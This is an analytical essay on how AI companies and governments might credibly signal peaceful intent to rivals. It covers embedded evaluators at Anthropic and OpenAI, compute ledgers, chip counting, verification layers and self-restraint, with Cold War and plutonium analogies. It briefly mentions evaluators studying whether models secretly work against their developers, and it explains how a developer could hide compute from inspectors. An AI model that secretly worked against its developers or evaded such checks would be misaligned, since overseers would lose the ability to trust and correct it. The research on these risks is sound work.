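On 5 September 1987, three Democratic members of the House of Representatives and their advisers spent several hours at the radar site and took photographs. They saw two enormous, unfinished buildings without working electronics. They thought the radar was very unlikely to be meant for guiding a missile defence, partly because the buildings had no protection against a nuclear attack. They did not consider it a violation yet, because it was not working. The Reagan administration still repeated the charge in a report to Congress that December. It objected to the radar's location and direction, which it already knew from satellites.

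Both American judgements were largely right. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and the government dismantled it. Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) describes it as an early-warning radar, which Soviet planners put inland because building farther north would have been harder and more expensive. The legislators had been right to dismiss the most alarming explanation, although the official Soviet one was false.

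Argentina's president invited the head of the rival government, who brought his own experts and returned the invitation. The Soviet Union opened its radar to visitors four years after the accusation. It invited opposition politicians, whose verdict the White House could ignore, and told them a cover story. It might have gained more by admitting that the radar was for early warning and letting the US administration's own engineers confirm that it could do little else.

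An AI company could not copy that second approach. A radar's size, frequency and construction limit what it can do, and an engineer can work out some of those limits by walking round it, but she cannot work out what a rack of chips can do that way.

### What AI developers have allowed so far

Officials from Britain, an ally, already test American AI models. In late 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They examined, among other things, whether the models could help with hacking or biological research. In 2025, both companies let the British institute look for weaknesses in their safeguards. These tests examine what a member of the public could do with a model, not what the American government might do with it.

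Private evaluators have had deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host "embedded" evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access".

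On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord is one page long and does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

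Anthropic acted first when it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, with many details still to settle. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

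Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in a few fixed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are generous for a safety review, but the exclusion of customer data would be a serious gap for a foreign government worried about strategic aims, because a military user would appear on the customer list.

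Under an earlier arrangement, METR had also been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three models, trained between July and October, that Anthropic had not released. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

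This is good evidence that access can correct what a company tells the public and reveal projects that outsiders would miss. But readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the accord. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, another safety organisation, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will monitor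 training runs.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour for six weeks from early December. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, so a rival looking for hidden projects would find nothing about those models in the public version.

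OpenAI also restricts conversations. If an employee it has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a similar rule, Kelly would have needed the institute's confirmation, or other proof, before reporting what the technician had told him.

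By late November, Anthropic had outsiders working in its offices, while OpenAI had signed agreements that fell short of Altman's promise. The assignments the two companies have announced for evaluators concern safety: whether models misbehave, whether safeguards hold and how fast research is moving. None involves checking whether a model serves a strategic aim.

### When the observer works for a rival

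Rivals can test each other's models without stationing staff in each other's offices. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's public models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse. Brundage thinks armed forces might eventually test one another's systems too. Such tests could reveal a weapon's limits but would be less useful with a general model.

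A developer has far less control over a foreign official with access to its offices and records than over an evaluator from its own country. If an American evaluator leaks a secret, the company can sue and refuse to work with her employer again. China's National Intelligence Law would bind a Chinese inspector as it binds a Chinese developer, and Beijing would assume that an American inspector reported to her government. American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even in California, so a company might need its government's permission before showing Chinese engineers its training code.

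Companies already worry about leaks from friendly evaluators. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. A developer that withholds those details from American readers will not show them to the Chinese government.

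Letting observers learn about the building could even make an attack more likely. Suppose that a visit lowers the receiver's suspicion from 15 per cent to 8, which is below the 10 per cent threshold used earlier and should be enough to prevent an attack. If the visitors also learn how to disable the cluster quietly, and this halves what the receiver stands to lose by attacking, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and the receiver attacks. The company can reduce this danger by keeping visitors away from the power and cooling equipment, which would tell them very little about the project's purpose.

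Accurate information may also be alarming. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Human researchers still directed the work, so this was not the runaway self-improvement that Rendall and colleagues think might lead a state to risk war. But a Chinese official who trusted the report and thought Anthropic honest would still have more reason than before to worry about American power.

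Brundage suggests using neutral auditors, who could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it. The rival would have to trust the auditor, and Beijing may regard an auditor such as METR as another American organisation. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it needs their permission to get in. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. An auditor from a country that both governments trust would also need the developer's permission and face the same pressure, though neither side could treat her as an agent of the other.

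Brundage also suggests sharing information in small steps, with each side revealing a little more as the other does. Argentina and Brazil did something similar. One side can take the first step alone, but if the other reveals nothing in return, the first side has to decide whether to reveal more anyway.

### Staged tours and longer stays

A government that wants to deceive visitors can prepare a site for them, as Biopreparat's managers did in 1991. A single announced visit strongly favours the host, but more visits make deception harder. If each unannounced visit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a staged site, 12 visits have about a 72 per cent chance of exposing it, provided that each gives the host a fresh opportunity to make a mistake. Later visits add much less if the visitors always see the same rooms and meet the same approved employees.

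The Hugging Face investigation shows the value of repeat visits. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Whether or not the gaps were deliberate, researchers who left after two days would have had less complete evidence.

Permanent access makes deceit even harder, because the host must keep up the pretence every day and involve more employees. An honest company has no pretence to keep up, so permanent access could distinguish it from a dishonest one. This works only if the strategic work has to happen where the observers are. If a dishonest company does its military fine-tuning elsewhere, it has nothing to hide in the project they observe and can keep up the pretence with almost no effort.

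Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and let international inspectors stay there to confirm the freeze. The inspectors couldn't vouch for the rest of the country, and in the same period North Korea was acquiring centrifuges to enrich uranium elsewhere. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied nearly two dozen of them.

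The inspectors in North Korea were still useful as a warning. When the country expelled them in December 2002, other governments knew at once that its policy had changed, almost four years before its first nuclear test. An AI company that sent its foreign observers home would give a similarly clear warning, but its government could finish fine-tuning a copy of the model for military work long before other states agreed on how to respond.

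## What would published compute allocations prove?

A company that doesn't want a rival's engineers on its premises could instead publish accounts of how it uses its computing power. Honest accounts would have to include the chip hours used by a secret training run on thousands of chips. The company can start without anyone's consent, and it can leave out the designs and code that a visitor might steal.

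### A ledger for one company

Suppose the company with the office assistant owns 100,000 chips. Its compute ledger would list the chips by type and location, the hours they ran, and what they ran. Over a year, the company would have 876 million chip-hours to account for.

| Use | Share | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 20% | 175 |
| Experiments and smaller runs | 33% | 289 |
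| Serving customers | 42% | 368 |
| Government work | 3% | 26 |
| Unexplained | 2% | 18 |

The last line represents a lot of computation, though it could have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and engineers forget to log failed jobs. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. In a year of about 31.5 million seconds, the cluster does 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million, or about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The unexplained 2 per cent comes to about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

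Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. This rough estimate suggests that the unexplained line could cover the training of a model that size. The company could train such a model in a year on 2,000 chips, or in about a week on the whole cluster.

GPT-4 is an old model by late 2026, and a rival that fears a decisive strategic advantage would worry more about the large training runs, which used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. But a bigger company can hide more compute within the same percentage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. On the assumptions above, 2 per cent of a year's computing on those chips would be enough to train GPT-4 about 20 times.

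The ledger would need to record operations as well as hours. Epoch AI observes that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because researchers wait between runs and fix errors. If readers misjudged utilisation on the experiments line by 10 percentage points, their estimate would be off by about 10^26 operations, or five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Amounts and purposes

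Even if the ledger accurately accounted for every chip-hour, the rival would learn how much training the company did but not its purpose. The entry for training the office assistant would be the same if the military had requested the model.

The category "serving customers" has a similar problem, because the customers may include an army or its contractors. The company could name its customers, at some commercial cost, but the list would not show what they asked the model to do. Compute listed under experiments may include work on AI systems that improve other AI systems. A rival worried about runaway progress would most want to know about this work, but it is also ordinary research for a company that wants a better product.

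The entry for government work looks more useful. A large and growing share would be a reason for concern, although the work might be routine administration, such as processing tax returns. A share of zero would be only mildly reassuring, because the government could run the model on chips the developer doesn't control. Such arrangements are already common in business. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Microsoft may have run OpenAI's models for its own customers using up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI had in its entire fleet. A ledger of the chips OpenAI controls would leave that work out.

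Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can confirm that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody still has to show that the limit prevents the harm governments fear. Their verification methods cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but they warn that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military applications. Military fine-tuning could use so little compute that rounding would hide it in the published figures.

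A true ledger would disadvantage a benign company and a strategic one about equally if both did the same training, because each would reveal something about its priorities to competitors. Publishing one wouldn't distinguish them unless the strategic company needed a large project of its own, which it would have to hide or describe falsely. Like a chip register, a ledger therefore supports a completeness claim better than a purpose claim, and it covers only one company's chips.

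### Counting chips from the outside

The rival could check the figure of 100,000 chips for itself. A large AI data centre gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts look in satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, this gives the power consumption of the machines inside. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips.

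The method can be very accurate. The analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

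For the company in the example, 100,000 H100s with their servers and networking would need about 145 megawatts. An outside estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could fall anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. It would reveal that a company had hidden half of its chips, but not a tenth. The 2,000 chips' worth of unexplained work would draw about 3 megawatts, far too little to notice this way.

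Permits and company statements narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six sources on the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Outsiders can check an American sender more easily than a Chinese one, because American local governments often put permits online, while the documents can be harder to find elsewhere and Chinese substations are often inside buildings. An intelligence service would have better cameras and other sources, but its images would still show the same cooling fans.

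Outsiders also miss whole sites. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent. The database is most likely to omit small data centres and those with little visible cooling. For many known sites, nobody outside the companies can say who rents the chips or what share each tenant has.

Another approach is to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres because only a few companies make advanced chips, while developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Outsiders can already estimate the total fairly well from Nvidia's sales figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Customs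 records can show which countries received chips, except smuggled ones.

Chips that never cross a border don't appear in customs records either. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips, so a foreign analyst needs satellite images to judge its size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's capacity at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

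### Checking what the chips did

An inspector who knows how many chips a company has still knows little about how they were used. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. An inspector has to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it has the properties claimed for it, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever task the inspector does worst. If inspectors would catch a lie 90 per cent of the time on three of the tasks but only 20 per cent on the fourth, a careful cheat faces about a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

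In principle, an inspector can do the first task without repeating the whole training run. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model during training. The inspector can load a random copy onto a computer that both sides trust and repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code. The result should closely match the next saved copy. If 2 per cent of the recorded stretches were false, and each test recognised a false one, 100 random tests would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one.

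This tests only the records the company hands over. To look for work it left out, the inspector adds up the chip-hours the declared jobs needed and compares the total with what the chips could have done, judging by power meters and other sensors in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart say this "compute accounting" aims to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. In the example, 18 million chip-hours remain, and whether that is too few depends on whether the rival would fear another GPT-4.

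Power use might also help inspectors tell training from customer service, as Hickey suggested, but Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to do any of the four tasks alone. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult if a well-resourced state tries to defeat it, though easier if inspectors can briefly see the code. Even a perfect classifier would confirm only that training was taking place.

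Baker and colleagues combine these and other methods into six layers of verification for agreements between states. In theory, each layer could carry out all four tasks. For a sender acting alone, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Layer | What the sender could do alone | What it needs from the receiver | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Switch on existing features and publish signed records | Trust in the chips' design and manufacture | Early versions on sale; mixed security record |
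| Devices that read traffic between chips | Install its own | Joint vetting of the devices | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated computation | Install meters and save training records | Joint vetting, and a computer both sides trust | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report false entries | A channel that staff are willing to use | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
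| Staff interviews | Make employees available | Interviewers | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Very little | All the work | Already in use; hard for third parties to check |

The sender could buy and install much of the equipment for the first three layers itself, but the receiver would have no reason to trust a meter that the sender had chosen and calibrated. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs, then take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody has changed them. If the receiver took part in this, the measure would no longer be unilateral.

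Even equipment that both sides have examined may not be secure. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies that it and AMD sell. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of these features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, but a pilot among partners is a much easier test than one in which a government has the means and a motive to cheat.

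Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They were more optimistic about physical access, which can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately. A sender that wants to avoid visitors therefore has to give up the methods closest to being ready.

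The company could still prepare for later checks by saving its training records now and publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Inspectors who arrived years later could then tell whether the saved records had changed, but not whether the records were complete.

Employees are the best hope for finding omissions, and a public ledger would help them do it. An engineer who maintains a cluster may not know what her employer has told a foreign government, but she can look for the cluster in a published list. Many people could notice an omission. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models, and neither count includes most of the people who build and run the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall if AI takes over more of the engineering, although some people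 might still be needed.

### What developers and governments publish

No leading developer had published anything close to the hypothetical ledger by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity in electrical power over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Information about how OpenAI divides that capacity comes mainly from the press. Epoch AI used newspaper reports to estimate the company's 2024 spending on computing at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running its models. In 2025 the split was roughly even between serving users and research and development.

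Anthropic revealed more when it applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, a filing covered in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free users accounted for at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

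Either a benign developer or a strategic one could have produced these accounts. A suspicious foreign analyst might be alarmed that Anthropic uses most of its compute for something other than serving customers, even though it says they want more compute than it has. But its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, which gave it a strong commercial reason to invest in its next model.

The filing also describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how the company divides it. It gives no figure in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip. The cost categories that Tom's Hardware describes do not separate government customers from others, since investors have less reason than a foreign government to ask about that distinction.

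Even so, the figures are more credible in a share prospectus than in a blog post, because American law lets investors sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. This is a case of tying hands, with a penalty that an American court would enforce. It may not reassure Beijing about secret work, however, because US securities law also lets the head of a national security agency, acting with the president's authority, exempt a public company's cooperation with the agency from the usual bookkeeping rules.

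Outsiders have to estimate most of the rest. Google and Meta each own far more compute than their leading AI laboratories use, and Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing its total capacity.

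Even if the leading developers published complete records of their compute use, much of the world's AI compute would remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest belongs to cloud companies, advertisers, smaller developers and governments, any of which could host a project without the five knowing.

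Governments have asked developers to disclose more about their computing power than governments publish about their own. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. The government did not publish the reports, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute they used for training and to show regulators on request, but it exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. Neither the United States nor China publishes a full account of the computing power that its armed forces and intelligence agencies use for AI, which is what each would most like to know about the other.

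### Japan's plutonium reports

Since 1994 Japan has published figures on its plutonium, a more obviously dangerous resource than compute. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it can go into new fuel or into bombs. Every year Japan's Atomic Energy Commission reports how much separated plutonium the country owns, where it is and in what form, and how much moved in or out of the main plants. At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes, roughly four-fifths of it in Britain and France, which had reprocessed fuel for Japanese power companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand.

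The IAEA checks Japan's nuclear material accounts far more thoroughly than anyone can check an AI company's compute accounts. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material and watch the stores with cameras. Since 2004 the agency has concluded each year that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

Japan's plutonium accounts have still contained gaps. In January 2003 the government said that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had 206 kilograms less plutonium than calculations predicted, about 3 per cent of everything the plant had separated since 1977. Officials later reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms, mainly by improving their estimates of how much had gone into waste or had never been in the fuel. Japan also left 640 kilograms out of its reports to the IAEA for two years, an omission that came to light in 2014. That plutonium was in fuel that engineers had loaded into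 an idle reactor in 2011 and removed unused two years later, and officials had considered it to be in use. There was no evidence of diversion in either case, but a disagreement about categories had kept enough plutonium for 80 bombs, by the IAEA's measure, out of the reports. A compute ledger would leave room for many more such disagreements, for example over whether to count the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models.

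China's complaints about the stockpile mostly concern its purpose, and the evidence for them comes from Japan's own figures. Fu Cong, then a Chinese disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee in October 2015 that Japan had far more plutonium than it needed, enough for more than a thousand warheads. Japan had planned to use the plutonium in power stations, including a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it consumed. But most of its reactors stood idle after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and in 2016 the government abandoned Monju, the prototype for the new reactors. The Commission promised in 2018 to reduce the stockpile, but it has since fallen by only about 3 tonnes. Japan still intends to open a large new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho.

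Some Japanese politicians have also given doubters reason for suspicion. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 that Japan should keep its nuclear power stations partly because they would allow it to make a warhead fairly quickly, though he did not propose making one. His remark showed that an honest civilian programme can have strategic value that its owners recognise, and no table of plutonium stocks could have disproved that.

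China's criticism is weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because Beijing has other reasons to embarrass Tokyo. China itself stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA after filing its figures for 2016. A receiver that doesn't want to be reassured can always find something in a ledger to object to, and the sender will struggle to tell whether the receiver is sincerely worried.

Japan's plutonium reports give other countries some protection if Japan changes its mind. If the government took plutonium from a declared store for a weapon, the store would shrink, and the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month. But an AI company could give its country's army a copy of a finished model without using anything up, and every entry in the company's compute ledger would still be correct.

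## What does costly self-restraint reveal about purpose?

Besides keeping honest accounts, a sender can give something up. The company with the office assistant could stop its training run for six months and let competitors take its customers. A rival government might conclude that a company rushing to win a strategic advantage would never have accepted that loss. This conclusion is sound only if stopping would have hurt a company with a military sponsor more than an honest one, which depends on what the company gives up.

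### Five ways to hold back

| Form | What a benign type loses | What a strategic type loses | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Time, and customers who move to competitors | The same, plus a delay to its strategic work unless a sponsor trains elsewhere | Hours or days |
| Capping compute | Some of the quality its customers pay for | More, if its aim needs the largest models | Days if it owns spare chips, a year or more if it has to buy and house them |
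| Leaving out a dangerous capability | A few specialised customers | The ability its sponsor may want most | Days or weeks, if retraining can restore the ability |
| Delaying release | Revenue | Revenue, but its sponsor can use the model meanwhile | No time at all |
| Publishing the model weights | Sales and trade secrets | Sales, and exclusive use of the model | Impossible for that model, but the next one can stay private |

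A pause delays both types equally if they need the same model. It is also easy to undo, because engineers can restart from the last saved copy of the model. If the company uses its chips to serve customers in the meantime, its power consumption may hardly change, and a rival watching from outside may not notice the pause.

Leaving out a capability has the best chance of distinguishing developers with a strategic aim from those without one. An office assistant would lose very few customers if it could not help design a virus, but it would be no use to a sponsor that wanted a biological weapon. Hacking is harder to leave out, because a model that cannot find flaws in software is also a worse programmer. Patell and Guest note that dangerous abilities may emerge by themselves as models become generally more capable, so a developer would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. Even then,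 a model without obvious weapons skills could speed up research that leads to a weapon.

Delaying a release may increase suspicion that a company has a strategic aim. In the units used earlier, suppose that trust is worth 10 and that a delay costs an honest company 6 in lost sales. A strategic company loses the same sales but gets back 2, because its sponsor has the model while nobody else does. The delay costs it only 4, so it has more reason to delay than the honest company. If 50 per cent of honest companies and 70 per cent of strategic ones would delay, a receiver whose initial suspicion is 15 per cent should raise it to about 20 per cent after learning of the delay.

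### Held back from whom?

Companies have recently begun to withhold some of their best models from the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release the model, because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies so they could fix their software before others developed similar models. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) discusses another restricted model, GPT-Rosalind.

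These decisions had a plausible safety purpose, but a foreign government could find them more worrying than a public release. Its engineers cannot test a model they have no access to, while the developer's government may already have it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute's *Center for Technology and Innovation*. That access is for safety testing rather than military use, but a Chinese analyst would still know that an American agency had used a system that nobody in China could try.

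Even when companies release their most capable models, they first use them internally for weeks, as IAPS's *Scaling Securely* observes. A rival that fears AI systems helping to build their successors would worry most about those weeks.

Publishing the weights ends this exclusivity. Anyone can then copy and run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot take it back. A sponsor that wanted an advantage over other states would lose much of it, so publication might distinguish such sponsors from those without a strategic aim, but only if the developer publishes its best model. A developer that trails the leaders gives up less, since its rivals already have something better. This weakens the signal from Chinese companies that publish their weights while American companies stay ahead.

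Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to criminals and rival states. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes fears that criminals could modify open models to find security flaws or get instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and that rival states could use them to advance their own AI. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published, into a tool for military intelligence. Days later Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies. Publishing the weights had put the same model within reach of both countries' armed forces, which limited any American monopoly but did not restrict the model to civilian use.

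### Osgood's strategy of small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known strategy for calming a rival through self-restraint. He thought the nuclear arms race was a pattern of responses that either side could reverse. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he told a student peace group at Harvard that each side answered the other's actions with a military move of its own and an equally hostile view of its opponent. If each hostile step provoked another, a conciliatory step might also be answered in kind. His example came from early 1961, when Moscow returned the surviving crew of an American reconnaissance plane and President Kennedy repeated that American spy flights over the Soviet Union had ended.

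Osgood set out the strategy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works as follows:

1. The sender announces that it intends to reduce tension, then announces a specific concession before making it.
2. It invites the rival to respond in some form but does not make the first concession conditional on a response.
3. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way the rival can verify.
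4. If the rival responds, the sender takes a slightly larger step. If not, it continues with small steps for a while.
5. It always keeps enough military strength to retaliate, and responds firmly but proportionately if the rival exploits a concession.

Announcing a step in advance makes it harder for the rival to dismiss it later as an accident or a budget cut. A single small step proves little, because a hostile state could take it without giving up much. GRIT relies on a series of steps, each of which would mean a real loss for a state that was only pretending. The first steps are unilateral, but the later and larger ones depend on the rival reciprocating, so a state whose gestures go unanswered never reaches the most convincing steps.

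### Kennedy stops testing in the atmosphere

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy said at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that he knew Osgood's book, and presents the initiative as an attempt to overcome mistrust that distorted how each side saw the other's proposals.

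The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its newspapers printed the speech in full, and its government soon stopped jamming most Voice of America broadcasts. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Within another five weeks, after years of failed negotiations, they concluded a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

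The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), concluded that the gestures had improved relations, though most had more psychological than military importance. Khrushchev, for instance, said he had stopped producing strategic bombers, which the Soviet Union was probably about to phase out anyway. Kennedy's pledge also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could go on testing underground. It carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before.

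It is hard to separate the effect of Kennedy's speech from that of the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. The Soviet Union also did not act afterwards as if it trusted American intentions. It had roughly 100 intercontinental missiles in 1963 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, although some of that growth was planned before the speech. At most, the case supports the conclusion that small gestures helped two governments reach a limited agreement they both wanted.

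Etzioni also found that the thaw slowed by the autumn for reasons that had little to do with Soviet conduct. West Germany objected, American officials worried that public hopes were running too high, and an election year was approaching. A government that restrains its AI companies would face similar pressures from allies and voters.

### Gorbachev cuts his army

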